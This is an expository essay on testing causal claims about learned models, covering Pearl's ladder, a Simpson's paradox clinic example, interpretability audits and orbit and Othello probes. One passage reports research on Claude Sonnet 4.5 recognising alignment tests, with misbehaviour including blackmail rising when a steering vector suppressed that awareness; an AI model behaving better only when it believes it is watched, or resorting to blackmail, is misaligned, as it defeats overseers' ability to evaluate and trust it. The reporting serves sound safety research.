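# Judging whether a learned model is causal: association, representation, causal structure and intervention

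## What it means to call a learned model causal

A learned model is a neural network or other predictor whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Hospitals use such models to forecast recoveries, banks use them to forecast defaults, and chatbots are learned models that predict text. People who build or study these systems often call one "causal", meaning that it has captured what causes what, not merely which things occur together. As evidence, some point to accurate predictions. Others show that a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, encode facts about the world, or that editing the activations changes the output. Still others recover a diagram of causes and effects from data, or check the model's predictions of what happens when somebody acts.

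"This model is causal" can be a claim about the world, that the model captures what causes what in the process that produced its data. It can also be a claim about the network, that some internal part of the model causes its output. These claims need different tests, and a result that establishes one can leave the other unresolved.

### Two claims under one name

Researchers use the phrase "causal world model" both for a representation that affects a network's output and for a model of cause and effect in the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use it in the first sense, for an internal representation of the state of the world that affects what the network outputs. One of their examples is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. An earlier team had found a single neuron in it that tracked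 the reviewer's sentiment. When they held the neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. This shows that the neuron affects the tone of the output, but it doesn't show what makes a customer happy with a product. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the phrase differently, to mean a model of the data-generating process from which one could compute how the environment would respond if someone changed part of it. A network might satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. It might also contain an accurate representation that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues describe a case in which one part of an internal state holds a good model of the world, but the later layers depend only on the other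 part.

A similar confusion occurs in feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues framed an early version of the problem as a choice between two kinds of score, and found that credit-risk modelling and biological discovery called for different choices. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model uses, and causal attribution, which identifies the features a person should intervene on. One of its small constructed examples includes a feature that scores low on TreeSHAP, a common attribution method, even though manipulating that feature would greatly change the outcome.

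*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects sentences from published applied papers that go beyond what attribution scores support. One has the form "Feature i caused the prediction", a claim about the model that anyone can test by changing the feature and running the model again. Another ranks features by their importance "for the underlying phenomenon". Rerunning the model cannot settle this second claim, because it is about the world.

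### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To state a claim about the world precisely, one needs a notation for mechanisms as well as for frequencies. The usual choice is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, it has four parts:

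- the variables of interest;
- background variables, or noise, whose values come from outside the model;
- one function for each variable of interest, giving its value from its direct causes and its noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

Take a clinic with three yes-or-no variables: severity S (1 if the patient is severely ill), treatment T and recovery R. Half of the patients are severe. Doctors treat severe patients with probability 0.8 and mild ones with probability 0.2. A mild patient recovers with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not; a severe patient, with probability 0.4 if treated and 0.3 if not. One set of equations that produces these chances is:

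- S = 1 if U_S < 0.5, otherwise 0
- T = 1 if U_T < 0.2 + 0.6·S, otherwise 0
- R = 1 if U_R < 0.8 + 0.1·T − 0.5·S, otherwise 0

Each U is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation, so here the arrows run from S to T, from S to R and from T to R. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not the numbers in the equations. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither causes the other.

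An intervention, written do(T = 1), sets treatment from outside for the whole population, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the equations, one replaces the line for T with "T = 1" and leaves the other lines alone. Conditioning, written P(R | T = 1), instead leaves every equation intact and selects the patients who happened to receive treatment.

### A treatment that helps and looks harmful

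Among 1,000 typical patients, the clinic's records would look like this:

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 250 | 500 | 350 |

In each row of the table, the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated patients. In the totals, 50% of treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of untreated patients, so the treatment appears to lower the recovery rate by 20 points.

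The reversal comes entirely from the weights. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe, while of the untreated only 20% are:

- P(R = 1 | T = 1) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50
- P(R = 1 | T = 0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

Under an intervention, severity keeps the share it has in the population, which is one half:

- P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65
- P(R = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

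Treating everyone would therefore raise recovery by 10 points compared with treating no one. Statisticians call this kind of sign change Simpson's paradox.

An association can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The observed rates are misleading because doctors had been prescribing the drug mainly to patients whom it suits. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an extreme case in which nobody who receives the better of two treatments recovers, because doctors reserve it for the oldest patients. If everyone received it, 40% would recover.

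Suppose someone trains a network on the clinic's treatment and recovery columns. A well-fitted network outputs 0.50 for treated patients and 0.70 for untreated ones, and these are good forecasts as long as the doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way. Changing the treatment input from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 0.20. This is a causal effect within the network, and anyone can confirm it by experiment, but at the clinic the treatment itself raises patients' chance of recovery.

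Adding severity as an input fixes the mismatch. Changing the treatment input now raises the network's output by 0.10, the same amount by which treatment would raise a patient's chance of recovery. The numbers agree because severity is the only confounder, a fact about the clinic that no one could learn by inspecting the network.

### The three rungs

Pearl's ladder of causation sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The ladder applies to claims about a network as well as claims about the world. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

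| Rung | A question about the clinic | A question about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Association, P(Y given X) | Do treated patients recover more often? | Do certain activations go together with refusal? |
| Intervention, P(Y given do(X)) | Would more patients recover if everyone received the treatment? | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient, who took the treatment and did not recover, have recovered without it? | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change to the activations would have led it to refuse? |

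In the right-hand column, association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, which would again be confounding, this time inside the network. A successful replacement of activations is evidence of what that replacement does under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues warn against calling the result "the" refusal mechanism or expecting it to hold for new kinds of attack.

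Experiments on a network are easy to run, and for some questions the rungs of association, intervention and counterfactuals coincide. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proves that for a language model's own computation, the observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions take the same form if one conditions only on the starting variable, the prompt. Association matches intervention here because nothing inside the model causes the prompt, so no confounder makes observing a prompt differ from setting it. In the clinic, treatment has causes that can also affect the outcome, so observing a treatment can differ from assigning it.

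The borders between rungs depend partly on convention. The average effect of a treatment among those who received it combines a hypothetical treatment with an observed one, so it can count as counterfactual in Pearl's notation. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) classes it as interventional because it requires no knowledge of how a single patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related. Estimating it requires the same data under either label.

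### Why data from one rung rarely settle the next

With severity on record, the clinic example may look solved: compare like with like, and the true effect appears. But the records do not force that calculation on anyone. Three different structural causal models produce exactly the same 1,000-patient table:

| Mechanism | Recovery under do(T = 1) | Recovery under do(T = 0) | Effect of treatment |
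|---|---|---|---|
| Severity influences treatment, and both influence recovery | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Treatment influences severity, and both influence recovery | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| A hidden factor determines severity, treatment and recovery | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

If treatment makes patients severely ill, the alarming comparison of totals is correct. If a hidden factor determines treatment, severity and recovery, changing the treatment has no effect, and recovery stays at its overall rate of 60%. Data from more patients would make the figures in the table more precise but would not show which model is right. A note in the files that staff assessed severity before treatment would rule out the model in which treatment influences severity, but not the one with a hidden factor.

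Bareinboim and colleagues proved the general result, which they call the causal hierarchy theorem. It states that data from a lower rung are almost never enough to answer questions on a higher one without further assumptions. Here "almost never" means that the exceptions, models in which the facts on a lower rung fix all the facts on a higher one, form a set of measure zero. If you draw a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over the models with a given set of observable variables, the probability of drawing an exception is zero.

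Exceptional models can exist even if the probability of drawing one at random is zero, just as a line has a midpoint even though a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing exactly on it. Such models are easy to write down. For example, let X be a fair coin flip and let Y copy X. Anyone who knows the observed frequencies and the effects of interventions in that system can deduce every counterfactual. However, all the exceptions concern the step from intervention to counterfactual. The step from association to intervention has none, because for every structural causal model there is another with the same observations but different intervention effects.

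The random draw is a mathematical device, and engineers do not pick mechanisms at random. Devices that simply copy an input are common, so a set of measure zero on paper may include systems that people meet every day. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version of the theorem that replaces probability with a topological notion of smallness. It follows that, for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, no statistical test could verify that a given system is one of the exceptions. No assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general can be verified statistically, even when the investigator knows the time order of the variables.

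A larger or more flexible network does not help either. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. They proved that for any true model, some network of this kind matches it on all three rungs. Training on observational data will not single out that network, because other networks fit the same data equally well but predict different effects of interventions.

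Causal inference from records is still possible, as Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly, but it requires assumptions as well as data. In the clinic, it is enough to assume that severity comes before treatment and is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. The table then yields 0.65 and 0.55.

Correct assumptions are also not enough on their own. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a language model has the observed frequencies wrong, its answers about interventions may be wrong too, however good its causal knowledge. Someone who knew the clinic's graph but believed that nine in ten patients were severe cases would predict 45% recovery if everyone were treated, which is 20 points too low.

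### Where a represented variable and a recovered graph belong

A variable that a network represents internally and a causal graph recovered from data have no obvious place among the three rungs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) proposes a place for each, using the example of a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. Turning camera images into variables, such as the position of the red block, belongs to the association rung. Working out which variables influence which lies between association and intervention. Choosing a push based on its effects belongs to the intervention rung, and only the analysis of alternative scenarios belongs to the counterfactual rung.

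Suppose a probe, a small predictor trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, recovers severity from a network trained on the clinic's data. This establishes an association between the activations and severity. It doesn't show whether the network uses the information, and it is not evidence about how severity affects patients.

It is harder to say which rung a graph belongs on. Bareinboim and colleagues treat it as carrying interventional information because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, which no table of frequencies can express. But the clinic's graph would have the same three arrows if treatment lowered each patient's chance of recovery by 10 points instead of raising it, so without data the graph does not determine even the sign of the effect. It shows which calculation to perform on the records. Another reason not to place a graph on the intervention rung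 is that observational data often narrow the candidates only to a set of graphs, which, as Kori and Russo note, may disagree about the effects of actions.

### Why the kinds of evidence do not form one ladder

Good prediction, internal representation, a recovered graph and correct predictions about actions are different kinds of evidence about a learned model, and a model can show one without showing those listed before it. The rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation are ordered, because all the counterfactual facts about a system determine its interventional facts, which include the observational ones.

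Suppose the clinic assigns treatment by coin flip. Severity no longer influences who is treated, so severe patients make up about half of each group, and about 65% of the treated and 55% of the untreated recover. A network trained simply to predict recovery from treatment in these records will output roughly 0.65 and 0.55, which are the correct recovery probabilities under intervention. It will do so even if nobody has drawn a causal graph, measured severity or looked for a representation of severity in the network.

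Wu and Wang state that randomisation identifies how outcomes would be distributed if everyone received the treatment and if no one did. It does not identify how the two outcomes are related in the same patient, so counterfactual questions remain unanswered. Kori and Russo apply the same reasoning to models that predict the result of an action. They count such a prediction as interventional if, for instance, the training data contain randomised actions. Otherwise, it is a forecast of what tends to happen when somebody chooses that action.

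Interventional data can also fail to stop a model from reversing the direction of an effect. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on simulated worlds. The test used 50 worlds in which X raises Y but a hidden confounder makes the two negatively correlated. Every query asked for Y under an intervention on X, and the network received four records from that world as context. When all four recorded interventions on X, the network got the direction of the effect right in 41 worlds and reversed it in 4, about as many as sampling noise would produce. A network trained the same way but given four passive observations was right in 7 worlds and reversed the effect in 29. With two records of each kind, there were 19 reversals.

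Xun then deleted the passive observations from the context of the network trained on mixed records, without retraining it, and the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. It already had the ability, but the observational records had suppressed it. None of these networks had to recover a graph to get the direction right. Anyone who judges such a model needs to know what data it receives in use as well as what data it was trained on.

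Behaviour can be evidence of causal structure. Richens and Everitt considered an agent whose decisions do not affect its environment and who chooses optimally under every one of a very large family of interventions on that environment. They proved that, for almost all such decision problems, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the agent's success. If the choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The premise is demanding because the interventions include every mixture of a broad class of changes to the environment's variables. The result supports the claim that the agent's behaviour contains a causal model of its environment. Because the proof uses only the agent's choices, it does not show which of the network's activations, if any, correspond to that model's variables.

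## Stating the claim before testing it

Anyone who wants to test whether a learned model is causal should first write down five things:

- the system, including the version of the model and, for a claim about the network, the layer or component;
- the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question;
- the permitted interventions, meaning what an experimenter may change and how;
- the population of inputs or cases that the claim covers;
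- the rival explanations that would survive even if the test came out as hoped.

People tend to leave out the rival models, although these determine how strong the conclusion can be. At the clinic, the estimand is the difference in recovery rate between treating everyone and treating no one. The three mechanisms that fit the clinic's records belong to one equivalence class, a set of models that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence. Because the estimand varies within the class, the records do not identify it. They do identify the recovery rate among treated patients, which is 50% under all three.

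The permitted interventions affect the size of the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if every positive review in a dataset is about a comedy and every negative one is about a horror film, no analysis of those reviews can separate sentiment from genre.

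### One sentence, three claims

The claim "the model represents sentiment" does not specify a quantity to measure. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) show what a more exact claim could look like in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used invented film reviews to look for a direction in the activations of GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, which are small by current standards. A direction here is a weighted sum of activations that is high for positive words and low for negative ones. They found such directions with five methods, including a probe and distributed alignment search, which chose the direction by how well swapping values along it changed the output.

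Calling the value of this weighted sum the "score", one can rewrite the vague sentence in three ways:

| Rung | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | In ordinary web text, words with extreme scores are positive or negative words | Independent labels agree with the scores on text not used to find the direction |
| Intervention | Giving a review the score of an opposite review changes the model's verdict in a stated share of cases | Swaps on new reviews, compared with swaps along a random direction |
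| Counterfactual | The model called this review positive, but would have called it negative with the score of a particular negative review | A rerun on this review with everything else held fixed |

Tigges and colleagues tested the associational claim by having GPT-4 label words and word fragments that had extreme scores in GPT-2 small. The scores matched the labels 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method used to find the direction. This shows that the sentiment of words is decodable from that layer.

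The interventional claim was tested on Pythia-1.4b by swapping scores along the direction found by distributed alignment search. This reversed the model's verdict on every invented review and on 53.5% of 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews. A random direction reversed 0.6%. The probe's direction reversed 86.4% of verdicts on invented reviews but only 16.8% on real ones. In GPT-2 small, the directions found by these two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means that they point the same way. If the two directions were as similar in Pythia, a small difference in direction accompanied a threefold difference in effect on real reviews.

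The claim behind the 53.5% concerns one model, at the layer that gave the best result, on phrases the model already classified correctly, since the researchers had removed the 17% it got wrong. This is much narrower than "the model represents sentiment". The result also doesn't rule out several alternatives. The direction might carry something that accompanies sentiment, such as whether the reviewer recommends the film, and other directions might work equally well.

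We can settle the counterfactual claim about one review with a rerun, but not with a percentage over many pairs. Joshi and colleagues set a higher standard with three steps: infer the hidden factors behind the observed run, make the change, then run the system forward with those factors fixed. In their view, ordinary activation patching only makes the change. Their standard seems too strict for a claim about activations alone, because the experimenter has the weights, the prompt and any random seed, so nothing hidden remains to infer. It is reasonable for a claim about sentiment, because "Had the network registered this review as negative" assumes that the swap alters sentiment and nothing else, which the rerun cannot show.

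### Two ways for a claim to outrun its evidence

Joshi and colleagues compare the quantity a claim requires with the quantity the method identifies. A rung mismatch occurs when the evidence is of a weaker kind than the claim needs. For example, a researcher might conclude from a successful probe that the model uses sentiment in its computation. The researcher can fix this by intervening on the model or by claiming only that sentiment is decodable.

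An identification gap occurs when the evidence comes from the right rung but is consistent with several answers. For example, replacing the activations of one group of components may change the output, but replacing those of another group might have the same effect, so the result does not identify a unique mechanism.

Suppose a method summarises each activation by two numbers, s for speech and m for music, and can rebuild the activation from them. The numbers s + m and s − m would work just as well, because half their sum is s and half their difference is m. Accurate rebuilding alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the pair that separates speech from music. Further assumptions or more varied data can narrow the possible pairs.

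Some ambiguity is harmless. A linear yes-or-no classifier works equally well with either pair of numbers, because any straight line that separates the cases using one pair has a counterpart using the other. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may need only the right group of coordinates, but that editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates. The estimand therefore determines how small the equivalence class has to be.

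*What's your Use Case?* (2023) had already proposed sorting mechanistic claims about networks by their rung on the causal hierarchy, with a different evaluation for each rung.

### An audit of how papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to estimate how common rung mismatches are. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, copied out its claims and graded each claim twice, once for the rung that the method can reach and once for the rung that the wording implies. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower the grade. The researchers defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the model and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed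 no correction.

One claim had no method that could be graded. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%) could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Most were one rung too high, typically patching experiments described as finding "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too high, typically probing results described with "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. Excusing the 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%.

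Seven language models then graded all the claims again. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method's rung. It was 0.56 for both the wording's rung and the size of the gap, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Even Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt. The published interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of grader, which seems to matter at least as much.

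The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently. Its grading instructions place the word on the counterfactual rung, but a checklist places "X encodes Y" under association. A probing result reported as "encodes" therefore has the largest possible gap under the instructions and no gap under the checklist.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that findings are untrustworthy, because it measures how readers could interpret the wording. Several groups had replicated one of the strongly worded papers among their worked examples. The audit is still a good reason to reword a sentence.

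Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked instead for identification gaps, asking whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one mechanism. Two human coders found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of 30 papers. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how their disagreements are resolved, offered a performance measure in place of assumptions. However, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be hard to detect. An earlier check of ten papers searched the main texts and also found none, but it relied on a single coder. Lin and Liu recommend that authors number their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed.

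### The pragmatic reply

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) doubt that researchers need a full causal account for their work to be useful. Their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering vector, a direction to add to or subtract from activations. When they subtracted it to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers found a serious problem with the tests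 even though their understanding of the mechanism was very incomplete.

Nanda and colleagues also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express activations as a small number of active features. They expected probes built on these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They discovered the problem by trying the probes on a task, after better reconstruction scores had failed to reveal it.

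Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They say the autoencoder probes failed because of such a gap between proxy and goal, since the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

The Sonnet example supports their answer. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the steering vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which could themselves have produced the 8%. They doubt that this happened, but call it an important confounder to check. They also mention that several other vectors also stopped the model from talking about being tested but didn't make it resort to blackmail, so a researcher who tried only one vector could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

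It is less clear that a theory of identification would have prevented the autoencoder failure. Joshi and colleagues say such a theory makes these failures predictable, but they leave tests of advance predictions to future work. Testing on different data, which Nanda and colleagues recommend, exposed the failure.

The sentiment experiments allow a rough comparison of the two views. If the invented reviews are the proxy and real reviews are the goal, testing on the proxy was enough to identify the right method, since distributed alignment search did best on both. But the proxy results were a poor predictor of the size of the effect. A direction found by subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one reversed 81.8% of verdicts on the invented reviews and 17.4% on real ones. Listing assumptions would not have produced the 17.4% figure, but a list that included the rival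 explanation "this direction works only on our template" would have given a reason to measure the effect on real reviews.

If the quantity to estimate is performance on cases one can sample, measuring performance on a sample is enough. A company that wants to know whether a monitor catches known kinds of misuse in its current traffic does not need to identify the monitor's internal causes. But Nanda and colleagues ultimately want methods that work on future models, which nobody can sample yet. Explanations that agree on every current test may still differ on those models.

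The pragmatic view has gained support. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and asking which factors in the context drove a model's decisions. Both are causal questions, and they need an estimand and a list of rival explanations as much as the older programme did.

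### Choosing the variables

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises a more basic objection that applies to both sides. The essay argues that estimands and causal graphs presuppose well-defined variables, which causal inference cannot supply. In an example it takes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change and over what period.

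The clinic could have the same problem. Suppose "treatment" covers two drugs that doctors prescribe equally often, one of which raises recovery by 20 points while the other does nothing. The average effect of 10 points is correct for this mixture, but a manager who gave everyone the same drug would see an effect of either 20 points or none.

"Sentiment" is ambiguous too. Tigges and colleagues examined 27 examples of negation, such as "never fail". In GPT-2 small, words like "fail" had negative scores in the first layers and positive scores later, once the network had processed the context. This change occurred in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how the researchers had found the sentiment direction. A word's sentiment on its own and its sentiment in context are therefore different variables, and a claim can be true of one but false of the other at the same layer.

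The essay recommends that researchers define each variable in plain language, use a language model to apply the definition, check the labels by hand, and publish the labelling procedure along with the code. The associational result for sentiment shows why this matters, because GPT-4 supplied the labels and the researchers checked them only cursorily. A commenter asked whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, could avoid such judgements. The essay's author replied that it still requires them in choosing the algorithm and input representation.

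Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. If the honest answers in a set of examples are also the formal ones, the label "formality" fits a feature found from them just as well as "honesty" does. They propose repeating the test with examples in which the honest answers are not always the formal ones.

The essay goes too far in calling interventions arbitrary until someone ties them to reproducible human judgements. People use judgement to choose the variables, but once the labels, pairs and swap are fixed, the number of verdicts that reverse doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some choices are also demonstrably worse than others. For example, a definition of treatment that lumps two drugs together gives wrong predictions once the mixture changes.

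Researchers still disagree about which variables to use inside a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that researchers can study neurons directly instead of extracting features first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. When neurons and trained directions steer equally well, steering results cannot show which are the network's own variables, so a claim about the network has to specify which units were used.

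## Testing what good prediction shows

People usually judge a learned model by its accuracy on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. High accuracy rules out many bad models, but several mechanisms may still fit the data equally well, as three did for the clinic's records. We can study this problem more closely with planetary orbits because we know the true mechanism and can simulate as much data as we need.

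### Two ways to predict an orbit

Isaac Newton's method uses force. A sun of mass M pulls a planet at distance r towards itself, giving it an acceleration of GM/r², where G is a constant. Starting from the planet's position and velocity, one computes the acceleration, updates the velocity, moves the planet a short step and repeats.

Johannes Kepler's older method uses geometry. The orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. From past positions, one works out the ellipse's half-length a, its half-width b, its eccentricity e (how elongated it is) and the period T. To find the planet at time t after its closest approach, one solves E − e·sin E = 2πt/T for the angle E. Measured from the sun, the position is then

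x = a(cos E − e), y = b·sin E.

This calculation uses no forces. The two methods give the same predictions for undisturbed orbits, so no amount of data from such orbits can show which method a predictor uses.

The predictions of Newton's and Kepler's methods differ once something disturbs the system. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 and the sun's mass suddenly doubles. Newton's method, given the new mass, predicts an ellipse whose closest point to the sun is one third of the old distance. Kepler's method, applied to the old positions, keeps predicting the circle until there are enough new positions to fit another ellipse.

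### When new inputs expose the difference

Testing models in conditions outside their training data can reveal differences that don't appear within it. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) describes models that predict the forces in a material under load. Models found from observational data had a mean error of 3.6% in a climate like the one they were fitted to, but in a hot and humid climate their error averaged 16.9% and reached 41.5%. Models found from interventional data stayed within 3.2% in both climates.

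The choice of new inputs matters, though. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), language models wrote programs to reproduce the rules of a small simulated world from recorded transitions. The experimenters accepted only programs that matched those transitions. On test cases that covered every branch of the true rules, programs from three language models were right only 33% to 43% of the time, while a program based on a written description of the rules was always right. Making the quantities ten times larger left the accuracy unchanged, so comparing ordinary and enlarged inputs would not have exposed the errors. The paper attributes the errors to the data and recommends collecting more informative transitions instead of using a bigger model. That advice is sensible, but results from three small language models are weak evidence that a stronger one wouldn't guess the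 rules better.

### A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 20 billion tokens (the discrete units a transformer reads) from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. To turn positions into tokens, they divided a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun) for each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide.

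On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they explained more than 99.99% of the variation. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The simulator generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, given above for E. A program with no force variable can therefore reproduce all of the training data, so the researchers could not have answered their question by making the model more accurate on the same kind of orbit.

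### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues instead studied how the network adapts to new tasks. A few examples can fit many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of those rules over others. If a network has learned that the moves in a game matter only through the board they produce, it should favour rules that depend on the board.

The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, is simplest when there are finitely many states:

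1. Choose the state to test for, such as the arrangement of tiles on an Othello board, and work out which inputs lead to the same state.
2. Invent a task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, on 100 examples with these labels.
4. Record the fine-tuned copy's answers on other inputs.
5. Repeat with 100 invented tasks, then compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

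There is no correct label for a state missing from the 100 examples, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. The paper's R-IB score is high if inputs that lead to the same state receive the same answer, and its D-IB score is high if inputs that lead to different states tend to receive different answers across tasks. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that always outputs the label 1 is perfectly consistent within states but never distinguishes between them, while one that outputs labels at random distinguishes between states but is inconsistent within them.

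Unlike an ordinary probe, this test changes the network's weights. It measures what the network does with a new task, whatever its activations encode.

### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to five kinds of network in two simple worlds. One was a lattice, where a walker on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. The other was Othello, where the networks trained on the move lists of 20 million games. After this initial training, called pretraining, each network's top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

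The table gives each score first for a network that started from random weights and then for one that had been pretrained.

| Network | Lattice: same state, same answer | Lattice: different states, different answers | Othello: same state, same answer | Othello: different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
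| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the lattice, pretraining generally helped, although scores were lower for lines with more positions. In Othello, pretraining made every network worse at telling boards apart and did not improve the transformer's consistency within a board.

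The networks seem to have grouped states by their legal next moves. On the lattice, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a network can always predict a legal move without telling them apart. Different Othello boards can also allow the same moves. The pretrained transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards shared their legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. All five networks scored lower on states that shared legal moves, both on the lattice and in Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

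Pretraining rewarded only legal moves, so this grouping is a reasonable solution to the task. It is also compatible with experiments in which editing an Othello network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. A network may use that representation to choose a move without relying on it to learn something new.

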